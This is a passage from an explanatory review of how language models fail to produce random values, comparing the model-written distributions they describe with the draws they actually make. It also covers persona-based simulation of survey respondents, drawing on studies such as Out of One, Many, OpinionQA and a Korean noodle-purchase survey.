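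$$\rho_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_{i+k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Independent draws have an autocorrelation near 0 at every lag. A list that alternates between heads (1) and tails (0) has an autocorrelation of about −1 at lag 1 and +1 at lag 2.

GPT-4 comes close to strictly alternating heads and tails when it predicts coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, gave models short histories of flips and read the token probabilities for the next one. GPT-4's probability of heads was 0.1% after a single head and 99.6% after a single tail. This alternation produces even totals of heads and tails, although neither probability is close to the 50% of a fair flip. Other models alternated less strictly and did not always favor the side that had come up less often. After four heads in a row, Llama 3 gave another head a probability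 of 74%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's digits were less predictable, but they were not independent either. When the prompt contained the full history, Gu and colleagues found slightly negative autocorrelations over roughly the first ten lags, because the model tended to move away from recent values. One history they published begins with all ten digits in a jumbled order, followed by all ten in a different order. Independent draws would do this about once in 7.6 million attempts. Across about 440 digits, the same history repeats a digit immediately only six times, when chance would give about 44 repeats. Yet in the published reasoning summaries, the model describes earlier draws as irrelevant.

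The pattern can be much cruder in batch generation. One of Gemini's lists began repeating the sequence 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 within the first 50 values and continued to the end. Another ended by repeatedly counting from 0 to 9. Such lists have nearly perfect digit frequencies but an autocorrelation close to 1 at lag 10.

The first value in a list has no earlier draws to balance, so it is in effect an independent draw from a different prompt. Across repeated batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither the first nor the second value followed the target distribution, and when the target was a normal distribution, the first value always fell within a very narrow range. A program that requests a list but uses only the first value would therefore gain little from batch generation.

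### How people compare

People are also poor at producing random sequences. They switch between heads and tails too often, avoid long runs, and keep the totals too even. Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared lists of 20 coin flips from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 with published results on people.

The models shared these habits and often exaggerated them. A fair coin switches sides on 50% of flips, and people switch on about 60%. Even at higher temperatures, most models averaged around five switches in eight flips, or about 71% of the seven chances to switch. More than 80% of people's sequences begin with heads, compared with over 94% of the models' sequences. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with HTHH, which a fair coin would produce in about one sequence in 16.

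The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, its mean squared error is 0.25, the same as always predicting a 50% chance of heads. The best predictions of human sequences have an error slightly above 0.24. Most models were easier to predict than people, with an error of 0.149 for Llama 3. Llama 3.1, at 0.248, did not show this exaggeration, and GPT-3.5 sometimes produced runs of five or more identical flips.

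The wording of a request affects models and people differently. When asked for a series of coin flips, people start with heads 87% of the time if the instructions mention heads first and 67% if they mention tails first. Qwen showed the reverse effect, starting with heads 47% of the time when heads was mentioned first and 91% when tails was. Llama 3 8B changed sides 65% of the time when it separated its flips with spaces, but only 38% of the time when it wrote them as one unbroken string, which means too many repeats.

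In *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, Harrison (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for lists of digits and compared its 10,000 responses with an earlier study of 37 people. Each row gives the share of neighbouring pairs of digits that fit the description.

| Neighbouring digits | GPT-3.5 | People | Random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 0.1% | 7.6% | 10% |
| Second digit one higher | 6.3% | 15.4% | 9% |
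| Second digit one lower | 7.8% | 16.9% | 9% |

GPT-3.5 avoided repeats far more than people did. A list of 300 random digits contains about 30 immediate repeats, but at GPT-3.5's rate most lists of that length would contain none. People counted up or down by one much too often, while GPT-3.5 did so slightly too rarely. Harrison presents the model's avoidance of repeats as an improvement on human performance, but GPT-3.5 was less random than people in this respect. This bias doesn't show in the model's overall digit frequencies, which were all between 9.9% and 10.3%.

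People also favour certain numbers, most famously 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, and instruction-tuned models choose 7 most often in that range too. The resemblance may not extend much further. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the models' choices with an existing account of number choice and finds that the top choice matches in only one range, 1 to 10. The models also avoid round numbers, which the account does not predict.

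Models differ enough that their lists may identify them. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) uses lists of integers, written without tools, to work out which of 51 labelled models produced them. Truly random draws would carry no information about their source.

These differences matter when researchers use a model to imitate human randomness. When they want real randomness, the problem is that the model's choices are predictable. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control. Consecutive assignments switched groups 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, so a doctor who always guessed the opposite of the last assignment would be right that often. The doctor could then use those guesses when deciding which patient to enrol next.

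### Lists of 100 values

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, tested batch generation with lists of only 100 values and concluded, as earlier reports had, that models struggle with sampling. Most models did better at recognising which distribution a situation follows, answering correctly more than 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as in tension with the earlier reports of failure, because they seem to suggest that models can approximate a target distribution, but the favourable results concern recognition rather than sampling.

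Their five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open chat model. The prompts described everyday situations, such as dice rolls, births per hour and waiting times in a coffee shop. Pass rates for a given model and distribution ranged from 0% to 55%, with the highest for Claude 2.1 on dice rolls. No model ever passed on births per hour. The average pass rate across all models and distributions was 11% with the basic prompt and 13% when the prompt also asked for the name of the distribution. Zhao and colleagues' batch results also average 11%, so the two studies are much closer on average than in their best results.

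The shorter lists made the test easier to pass, since a list of 100 values fails at the 1% threshold only if its cumulative frequencies miss the target by about 16 percentage points or more. The test may have been most lenient for the normal distribution, because the prompt gave an average test score of 70 but no standard deviation, which left the target partly undefined. The older models passed no more often than the newer ones despite this easier test, so they were probably worse samplers.

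Gu, Pang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 produce 100 values one at a time within a single conversation. For a 70/30 draw, the average p-value rose from almost zero to 0.26, which comfortably passes the test. The other four distributions still failed on average. As with Gemini's digits, showing earlier draws helped most when the model only had to keep a few simple counts in balance.

Neither study's pass rate accounts for order, because the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests give the same result for any ordering of the list. A model that counted from 0 to 9 a hundred times would pass a test for uniform digits with a p-value of 1.

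## Describing a distribution compared with drawing from it

A model that draws badly from a distribution may lack the right probabilities, or it may have them and fail to use them. GPT-4o's 70/30 draws look like the second case, because the model described the target correctly but answered A in every call.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between writing out a distribution and drawing from it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They calculate it by dividing the TV of a model's 30-item lists by the TV of its written distributions and subtracting 1. On survey and book-preference questions, Anthropic's Opus model had a TV of 0.325 for its lists and 0.226 for its written distributions, a gap of 44%. For GPT-3.5, the gap was 9%. Part of the gap may come from sampling noise, which affects the lists but not the written distributions. The gap is far wider when the model gives only one draw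 per call.

### Ten prompts for the same five targets

Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on GPT-4o. The targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 draw, a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call, with 200 calls per target. The ninth asked for a list of 20 draws. The tenth asked only for the probabilities, and a random number generator then made 200 draws from them.

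| What the prompt does | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Asks for one draw | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's own earlier frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apologises for unclear instructions and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Describes the bias as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names the bias and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws that match the target | 0.50 |
| Gives four reasoning steps to follow silently | 0.43 |
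| Gives the textbook sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities | 0.03 |

A model that always returned the most likely answer would have an error of 0.54, and most of these prompts barely improve on that. The two exceptions were the silent reasoning steps, which cut the error to 0.11 on the fair coin, and naming the bias, which cut it to 0.13 on the 70/30 draw. Neither prompt worked across the other targets.

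The written probabilities were essentially perfect. With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.04 on these targets, so noise from the outside generator can account for the entire 0.03 error.

The lists are also descriptions of the target distribution. Jang and colleagues requested ten lists for each target and found nearly the same order every time. The lists for the fair coin alternated between heads and tails, and those for one uneven target grouped repeated values together. The collapse returned when the researchers requested one-item lists, with errors of 0.30 to 0.60, compared with 0.05 or less for ten-item lists on all four targets tested. A program can still get a usable draw from a longer list, but it has to pick the position at random.

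Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same contrast. Their lists had a TV of at most 0.05 on every target, while their single draws had a TV above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases.

Wording can matter more than the ten prompts suggest. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had an average TV of 0.25, about the same as always returning the more likely side. The best wording for this model gave the probabilities of both outcomes and halved the error to 0.12, which is still large. The best wording differed from model to model.

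### Is describing just copying?

In the ten-prompt study, each prompt states the target distribution. To describe a 70/30 draw, GPT-4o only has to repeat two numbers from the prompt, which a simple text search could also do. The 0.03 therefore doesn't show that the model has any information beyond what is in the prompt.

Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than drawing from it. They reply that real applications pool many single draws, when asking for a description would give a more accurate result. This is a good practical argument, but it doesn't answer the objection to the broader claim that the model knows distributions it cannot sample from. Testing that claim requires targets that the prompt doesn't contain.

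On 100 US opinion poll questions, GPT-4o's written distributions had a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of simulated respondents. The two errors were almost uncorrelated across questions (0.008), so an accurate written distribution for a question did not predict accurate simulated answers.

However, the draws are easy to beat. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than the 0.455 to 0.550 scored by the unadjusted token probabilities. The written distributions scored 0.226 to 0.291, so they contained information about the groups, although some of the prompts had included actual results for similar questions.

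Written distributions can also score well because they are too even. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared three open models with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. When OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct was not told to imitate a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the distributions it wrote, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia matched well because its answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and the model's written distributions are also flat.

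In the same study, Liu and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from each country. The written distribution and the token probabilities had different top answers on 37% of questions. This casts doubt on the idea that the model has the right distribution and its draws merely exaggerate the most likely answer, because the two methods would then always agree on the top answer. Both methods came about equally close to the most popular human answer, so the advantage of writing the distribution lay mainly in the spread of the percentages.

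A written distribution can therefore match a population well and still be a poor guide to what the model will answer. Across six models and three other sets of questions, Liu and colleagues found that mixing the written distribution with the token probabilities raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but also raised the total variation distance from the human results from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture better reflects what the model will answer, but it doesn't change those answers.

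Coin flips can test a model without relying on its knowledge of public opinion. Xiao and colleagues generated 100 flips in Python for each of eleven coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether each set of flips came from each coin. The model couldn't answer by copying, because it had to compare the stated probability with the flips. It was good at rejecting the wrong coins, and most of its mistakes were rejections of the right coin when chance had moved the frequencies slightly away from that coin's probability.

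The researchers then had the same model generate the flips and judge them in the same way. It now usually failed to match the flips to the coin they were meant to imitate, except when the probability was 0 or 1. The flips contained too many 1s. So the model could detect in a finished set of flips the kind of error it made when generating them.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turn description into a general method for getting more varied answers. It also works for requests with no stated target, such as a joke or a story. A shortened version of their prompt would read:

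> Write five possible responses to the request, each with a numeric probability. Choose them at random from the full distribution.

A variant asks for unusual responses only, for example those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit makes the responses more diverse.

Suppose the request is to name a US state, and the model writes California 0.12, Texas 0.10, New York 0.08, Florida 0.06 and Ohio 0.04. These add up to only 0.40, because the list leaves out the other states. To draw one answer, a program divides each written probability $\hat p_i$ by the total:

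$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{\hat p_i}{\sum_j \hat p_j}$$

This gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which the program uses to draw one of the five states, as a decoder draws a token. The other 45 states cannot be drawn in this call. They can appear only if the model lists them in a later call.

Zhang and colleagues explain why asking for a distribution can help even when a model nearly always gives its most likely reply. When asked for one joke, the model's most likely reply is a typical joke, but when asked for a distribution, it is a list of different jokes with probabilities, so that single reply contains some variety. The same reasoning explains why GPT-4o could write "70% A, 30% B" in the ten-prompt study, where the correct description was a single fixed answer.

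The method raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. Larger models gained more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improving 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions. In another test, models played people whom a persuader asked to donate to charity, and the method brought their donations closer to those of real participants. Quality falls when a model generates too many responses in a single call, so the creative-writing tests used five per call.

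Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers, rather than from the probabilities. Human judges rated the diversity of pairs of responses from 1 to 4:

| Task | One response per call | Five responses per call | Five responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Also asking for probabilities helps more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

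These results provide little evidence about whether the written probabilities are right. The creative-writing tests measured diversity across all the responses, rather than drawing one according to its written probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues mainly tested diversity, and examined the probabilities themselves in an appendix on closed sets of answers, such as countries and programming languages.

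The most direct check uses the US states. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for the states in ten replies, then compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, was only 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match. But an average over ten replies can be much more accurate than any one of them. The target was also frequency in text, and someone who wants the states to be equally likely, or in proportion to their population, would need different probabilities.

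When the prompt asks about a population, Verbalized Sampling is almost the same as asking the model to describe the distribution. Jang and colleagues tried both on their 100 survey questions and found errors of 0.23 and 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Three meanings of "knows the distribution"

Saying that a model "knows the distribution" can mean that it can name the distribution, write out its probabilities, or assign those probabilities to its own next answer. An example from the tests by Arabi and colleagues shows how much these abilities differ. A trial succeeds with probability 0.551, and someone repeats it until the first success. The target is the number of trials this takes.

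To name the distribution, the model has to answer "geometric" and repeat the parameter, 0.551. To write out the probabilities, it has to calculate

$$P(k) = (1-p)^{k-1}p$$

for each number of trials $k$, which gives 0.551, 0.247, 0.111, 0.050 and so on. To draw from the distribution, it doesn't have to write any of these figures, but its next-token probabilities have to match them. If each number is a single token, the logit of "1" must be 0.80 higher than that of "2", which must be 0.80 higher than that of "3", and so on down the list.

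Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave the right name and parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets in five of six common families of distributions. The task was fairly easy, because the prompt contained the parameters and the model only had to supply the name. For coins it didn't need even the name, since the question asked for two probabilities that were already in the prompt.

Asking for written probabilities worked much worse. Arabi and colleagues used Verbalized Sampling, which asked for five outcomes with probabilities, on 100 targets described in formulas or words. Most of the lists were unusable. With the published prompt, the probabilities were all zero for 46 targets, and the lists for another 14 contained only impossible outcomes. The best version of the prompt named the possible outcomes, and its usable lists had a median TV of 0.71. Pooling ten lists for each target and drawing from the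 result gave an excess TV of 0.52, only slightly better than the 0.59 for ordinary draws.

So this model's failure to draw from a distribution is not simply a failure to act on probabilities it can write down. But only one family of distributions appeared in both the naming test and the writing test, so the two results mostly concern different targets. A list of five also cannot cover a target with many outcomes. If 20 outcomes are equally likely, even the best possible list of five has a TV of 0.75. The model is also very small. Zhang and colleagues tested much larger models and found that the method's benefits grew with size, so a larger model might write these probabilities far more accurately.

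*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on behavioural science, compares models' written distributions with their simulated answers. Models that do well at one tend to do well at the other, and most general-purpose models are more accurate when they write the distribution. However, Centaur-70B, a model tuned on data about human behaviour, ranked second when the researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it to write the distribution. Testing only written distributions would therefore have missed one of the best simulators in the comparison.

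## Simulating the answers of survey respondents

Most researchers who use a language model in place of survey respondents sample one answer per call instead of asking the model to describe the whole distribution. They use persona prompting, in which they ask the model to answer as a person with given traits.

The researcher takes traits from a real respondent or draws them from census or survey figures. A template turns the traits into a short description, such as a married 52-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school diploma who leans Democratic. The survey question and its options follow, and the model gives one answer. After hundreds or thousands of calls with different descriptions, the researcher counts the answers and treats their shares as an estimate of public opinion. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports that the method was popular among survey researchers by mid-2025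 and that some startups offering AI replacements for human respondents had reached high valuations.

With $b$ for a set of traits and $y$ for an answer, the estimate is

$$P(y)=\sum_b P(b)\,P(y\mid b)$$

The census or survey supplies $P(b)$, the share of the population with each set of traits $b$. The model has to supply $P(y\mid b)$, the share of people with those traits who would give answer $y$. Each call to the model is supposed to be one draw from $P(y\mid b)$.

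### Early results with GPT-3

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called the procedure silicon sampling and tested it on GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. They saw it as a way to correct for the unrepresentative mix of people who write on the internet. It corrects only $P(b)$, so it works only if the model already reproduces each group's answers accurately.

Their main test used participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. For each participant, they wrote a first-person backstory with up to ten traits, including party and ideology. They ended it with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for, then read GPT-3's token probabilities for the two main candidates.

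| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Personas that matched their respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

The 2020 result is notable because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. But the backstories made many of these votes easy to guess. Personas of strong partisans matched their respondents 97% of the time in all three years. For independents who leaned towards neither party, the match rate was between 53% and 62%, not much better than chance.

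The test also provides little evidence about sampling, because Argyle and colleagues gave each persona the vote to which GPT-3 assigned the higher probability. A persona with a 55% chance of voting Republican therefore counted as a Republican voter. They did sample answers in another test, in which GPT-3 was given a respondent's answers to eleven questions and generated the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data. The average difference was −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, although positive and negative differences can cancel out in such an average.

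### Whose opinions appear

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public and 60 groups within it. They used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, a collection they named OpinionQA, and read the token probabilities of the answer options. For a question with $N$ ordered options, their score is

$$1-\frac{W_1}{N-1}$$

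where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the model's distribution and the group's. A perfect match scores 1.

On most topics, models given no persona differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models did. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any large group of real people would give. Persona prompts moved most models only modestly towards the group named. People over 65, widowed people and Mormons remained poorly represented.

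The score favours models that spread their answers evenly. Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83 without using any information about the group, while one that always picks the group's most popular answer scores 0.67. The small base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.82 for all five ideological groups, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for text-davinci-003. Ada's higher scores may therefore be due more to evenly spread answers than to information about public opinion.

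Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found strong evidence for this explanation. They gave 43 models, without personas, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. People's answers are spread much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. Respondents split almost evenly by sex, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A given model's answers were about as spread out on one of these two questions as on the other.

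Much of the difference between models came from a preference for the option labelled "A", which was strongest in small models. To remove this preference, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. Base models' averages were close to an equal split on every question, but a model can average an equal split without being undecided in any single call. For example, a model that always picks "A" always answers "male" when "male" is listed first and "female" when "female" is listed first, which averages to 50/50.

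As a result, the models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. The same explanation held for surveys used in earlier studies. It applies less well to the largest models, since instruction tuning brought models with more than 70 billion parameters somewhat closer to the census. Survey comparisons still need shuffled answer options and a baseline that splits responses equally among them, or a good score may mean little.

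### Close averages with too little spread

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 with personas based on the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. The model rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each persona, and the researchers generated 30 simulated respondents for nearly every real one.

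The average simulated rating of every group was within one standard deviation of the human average. This is a loose standard, since a standard deviation was about 20 points, but the ranking of the groups was also largely right. The simulated ratings were much less spread out than those of real people, especially for racial and religious groups. The averages were less accurate within parties. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, with errors of 10 to 20 points, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme.

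An average can be right while the spread is wrong because the variance of a population has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid b]\bigr)+E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid b)\bigr]$$

The first term is the variance between the averages of different groups. The second is the average variance among people in the same group.

Suppose half a population are Democrats, who rate a party 70 on average, and half are Republicans, who rate it 30 on average. Within each half the standard deviation is 20. The overall average is 50 and the variance is 20² + 20² = 800, a standard deviation of about 28. A model that answers 70 for every Democrat and 30 for every Republican gets all three averages right, but the standard deviation of its answers is only 20 because it omits the disagreement within each party.

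Exaggerating the difference between the parties can hide this loss. If the personas answer 78 and 22 instead, the overall average is still 50 and the standard deviation is back to 28, both matching the real population. But the gap between the parties is 56 points instead of 40, and nobody disagrees with their own party. Checking only the overall average and standard deviation would miss both errors.

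Bisbee and colleagues show what these errors would do to the design of a real study. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party has grown since 2012. The number of respondents needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n\approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In the human data the change was 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. The simulated data put them at 12.5 and 16.1. The published calculation, which is slightly more exact than this formula, gives 129 respondents for the human figures and 16 for the simulated ones. The low standard deviation contributes more to the difference than the exaggerated change. If the human figures are right, a study with 16 respondents would detect the change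 only about 15% of the time.

Relationships between traits and opinions were also unreliable in the simulated data. When Bisbee and colleagues regressed the ratings on respondents' traits, 48% of the coefficients from simulated data differed significantly from the human ones. About a third of the coefficients that differed had the opposite sign.

The results also changed when OpenAI updated the model. The researchers ran the same prompt in April and July 2023. On average, a rating of 0 in April had become 19 by July, and 100 had become 94. Nobody can repeat the original experiment, because the April version is no longer available.

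Models also lose variety on tasks that don't involve opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) evaluates 34 models on a verbal fluency task, in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible number of words on average, but no model's simulated participants varied as much as real people do. Combining several models, so that the participants did not all share the same knowledge, did not raise the variation to the human level.

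### Differences between people and within one person

In a more recent test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 20 Pew questions as each of five personas, 50 times per persona-question pair. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the 100 pairs, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time for 80 of the 100.

This consistency is not necessarily a mistake, since a real person who answered the same question 50 times might also give the same answer each time. The error comes from using one persona to represent everyone who shares its traits. Two women of the same age, race, education, income and party can disagree about immigration, and each can hold her view firmly. Most of the variation missing from the simulation is between such people, rather than within one person's answers.

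Overall totals can hide this error. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group would answer yes to a question, so the overall share is 50%. If every persona from the first group answers yes and every persona from the second answers no, the simulated share is also 50%, but the gap between the groups is 100 percentage points instead of 20. The vote totals from GPT-3 could have hidden errors of this kind, because each persona received its more likely vote.

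If a group's traits almost determine the answer, a model loses little by giving every persona in the group the same answer. This fits GPT-3's success with strong partisans and its failure with independents. It also suggests that persona descriptions should include traits that predict the answer. When Bisbee and colleagues described only a persona's demographics, errors rose sharply for ratings of the parties, Muslims, and gay and lesbian people. Describing only the persona's politics worked about as well as the full description.

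The better test of a simulated population pools the answers of many personas and compares them with real answers. Jang and colleagues did this with 100 personas, each with six traits, and 100 Pew questions with five ordered options. GPT-4o answered each question once per persona. The total variation distance between the pooled and real answers was 0.46, of which sampling noise would account for at most 0.08. When the model instead wrote out the distributions, the error was about half as large (0.22).

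Mismatched traits do not explain the personas' failure, because the error was 0.48 even when the researchers drew new personas from each question's actual respondents. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also had lower errors when they described the distribution (0.24 to 0.29) than when they answered as personas (0.44 to 0.53). Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions had a lower error than its personas (0.34 compared with 0.49).

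None of these tests measures the missing variation directly. Doing so would require comparing a persona's answers with those of many real respondents who share all six traits, and most surveys have too few people with each combination.

### Asking for a group's answers

A researcher can also ask a model how a whole group, such as Democrats, would answer, instead of simulating individuals. Meister and colleagues did this with five models and three sets of questions. Two sets came from US and international opinion surveys. The third was new and asked people how likely they were to read particular books, which tests whether a model can predict a group's tastes and not only its politics.

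The models did worse on books than on US opinion questions, and their errors followed stereotypes. They greatly overestimated how much Democrats want to read:

| Answer about a book | Real Democrats | Simulated Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to read it | 33% | 13% |
| Very likely to read it | 12% | 25% |

Showing the model the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced this bias. It also improved the overall results of every model except GPT-3.5. But this method requires that someone has already surveyed the group on related questions.

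Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the distributions for the US opinion and book questions. The workers' estimates had a TV of 0.250 from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written distributions. The researchers did not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing what members of the other party think. Estimates only slightly better than such guesses are not good enough to replace a survey.

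### The noodle survey

Public surveys may appear in a model's training data, so a model could do well by recalling published results. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, avoided this problem by using an unpublished Korean survey from 2010. Its 52 respondents, all in their twenties, imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions. They said whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions.

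Moon and colleagues compared the models with two simple predictions based on the human answers. One used the pooled distribution from all 12 promotions every time. The other gave every simulated shopper the human average for that promotion. For the number of packs, the results were:

| Prediction | Error in the average | Wasserstein-1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human distribution | 0.58 | 0.64 |
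| Human average for each promotion | 0 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate averages of the ten models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most accurate distribution. Anyone interested in the spread would therefore have chosen the wrong model by comparing averages. No model beat the pooled human distribution on either measure, so even the averages were only moderately good. The persona descriptions stated how many packs each person bought per week, which should have made the task easier.

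The models predicted brand choice much better. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, missed the brands' shares by 5.5 percentage points on average, while using the pooled human shares as the prediction missed by 18 points. Part of the model's success may come from the prompt, which gave each respondent's usual preferences among the three brands. Four models always answered yes when asked whether to buy at all. They were off by only 4.8 points because about 95% of real respondents also said yes, but their answers showed no effect of the promotions.

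The pooled distribution is hard to beat because the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly in this survey, and a researcher who simulates a survey to avoid collecting data would not have it. The models may still be useful even though they did worse, but what they captured about each promotion improved their predictions less than the lack of variety in their answers worsened them.

Asking the models to reason before answering made their distribution of answers match the respondents' slightly less closely. Averaged over all models and questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, rose from 0.264 without reasoning to 0.290 with structured reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer.

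### The case for simulation

Defenders of simulation mostly argue that it should complement surveys, not replace them. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) see an opportunity to test theories of human behaviour at great scale and speed. *Position* (2025) points to the weaknesses of human data, such as high costs, unrepresentative samples and people who decline to answer. It proposes using simulations to pilot large policy changes and explore situations that researchers cannot create. Argyle and colleagues suggest trying out question wordings and choosing measures before paying for human respondents. One of their studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

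The evidence supports some of these uses. In the study by Bisbee and colleagues, the simulated answers mostly ranked groups correctly by warmth, and the best models in the noodle survey predicted which promotions would favour which brand. Such results could help someone choose which of several ideas to test first. Simulated answers are a poor choice for a pilot meant to set the sample size, because that calculation depends on the spread of the answers. Simulating answers about untested policies is riskier still, because there are no real answers to compare with the simulated ones.

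Real surveys also have errors. Bisbee and colleagues concede that the ANES could be further from the truth than ChatGPT, though they consider it irresponsible to assume so. Non-response is unlikely to explain why the personas' answers varied so little, because the personas had the traits of people who did respond, and those people disagreed with one another far more than the personas did.

Another defence is that critics used a poor measurement method. This is a fair objection to studies that relied on token probabilities, which Meister and colleagues found to be the least accurate way to get a group's distribution. But it supports asking the model to describe that distribution, not pooling the answers of personas.

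Reports from outside political science are also mostly negative, though weaker as evidence. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared 2,000 US adults with a matched set of personas and found that the personas failed on both political and non-political questions. Their publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and has a commercial interest in that result. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, found too little variety among simulated cybersecurity experts, but their comparison with individuals included only six real experts. They consider models useful for piloting a survey and generating hypotheses, but not for replacing the experts.

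### Varying the wording and the order of options

A researcher who needs only the overall distribution can ask the model to describe it. But some projects need a separate answer from every persona, for example when the simulated people will later interact. For these projects, Jang and colleagues propose changing the prompt from call to call.

Their method randomly combines four orders of the options, three wordings of the question and three ways of placing the persona in the prompt, which makes 36 versions. Each persona still answers once, so the cost stays the same. With $K$ versions, the chance that a persona with traits $b$ gives answer $y$ becomes an average:

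$$P(y\mid b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(y\mid b,\text{version }k)$$

If the model always answers "agree" to 24 versions and "disagree" to the other 12, the average is 67/33, even though its answer to each version never varies.

On the 100 Pew questions, this reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 of the questions, changing the order lowered the error by 0.064 and changing the wording by 0.059. Doing both lowered it by 0.105, and moving the persona added almost nothing. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words had little effect.

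| Model | Fixed prompt | Varied prompt | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
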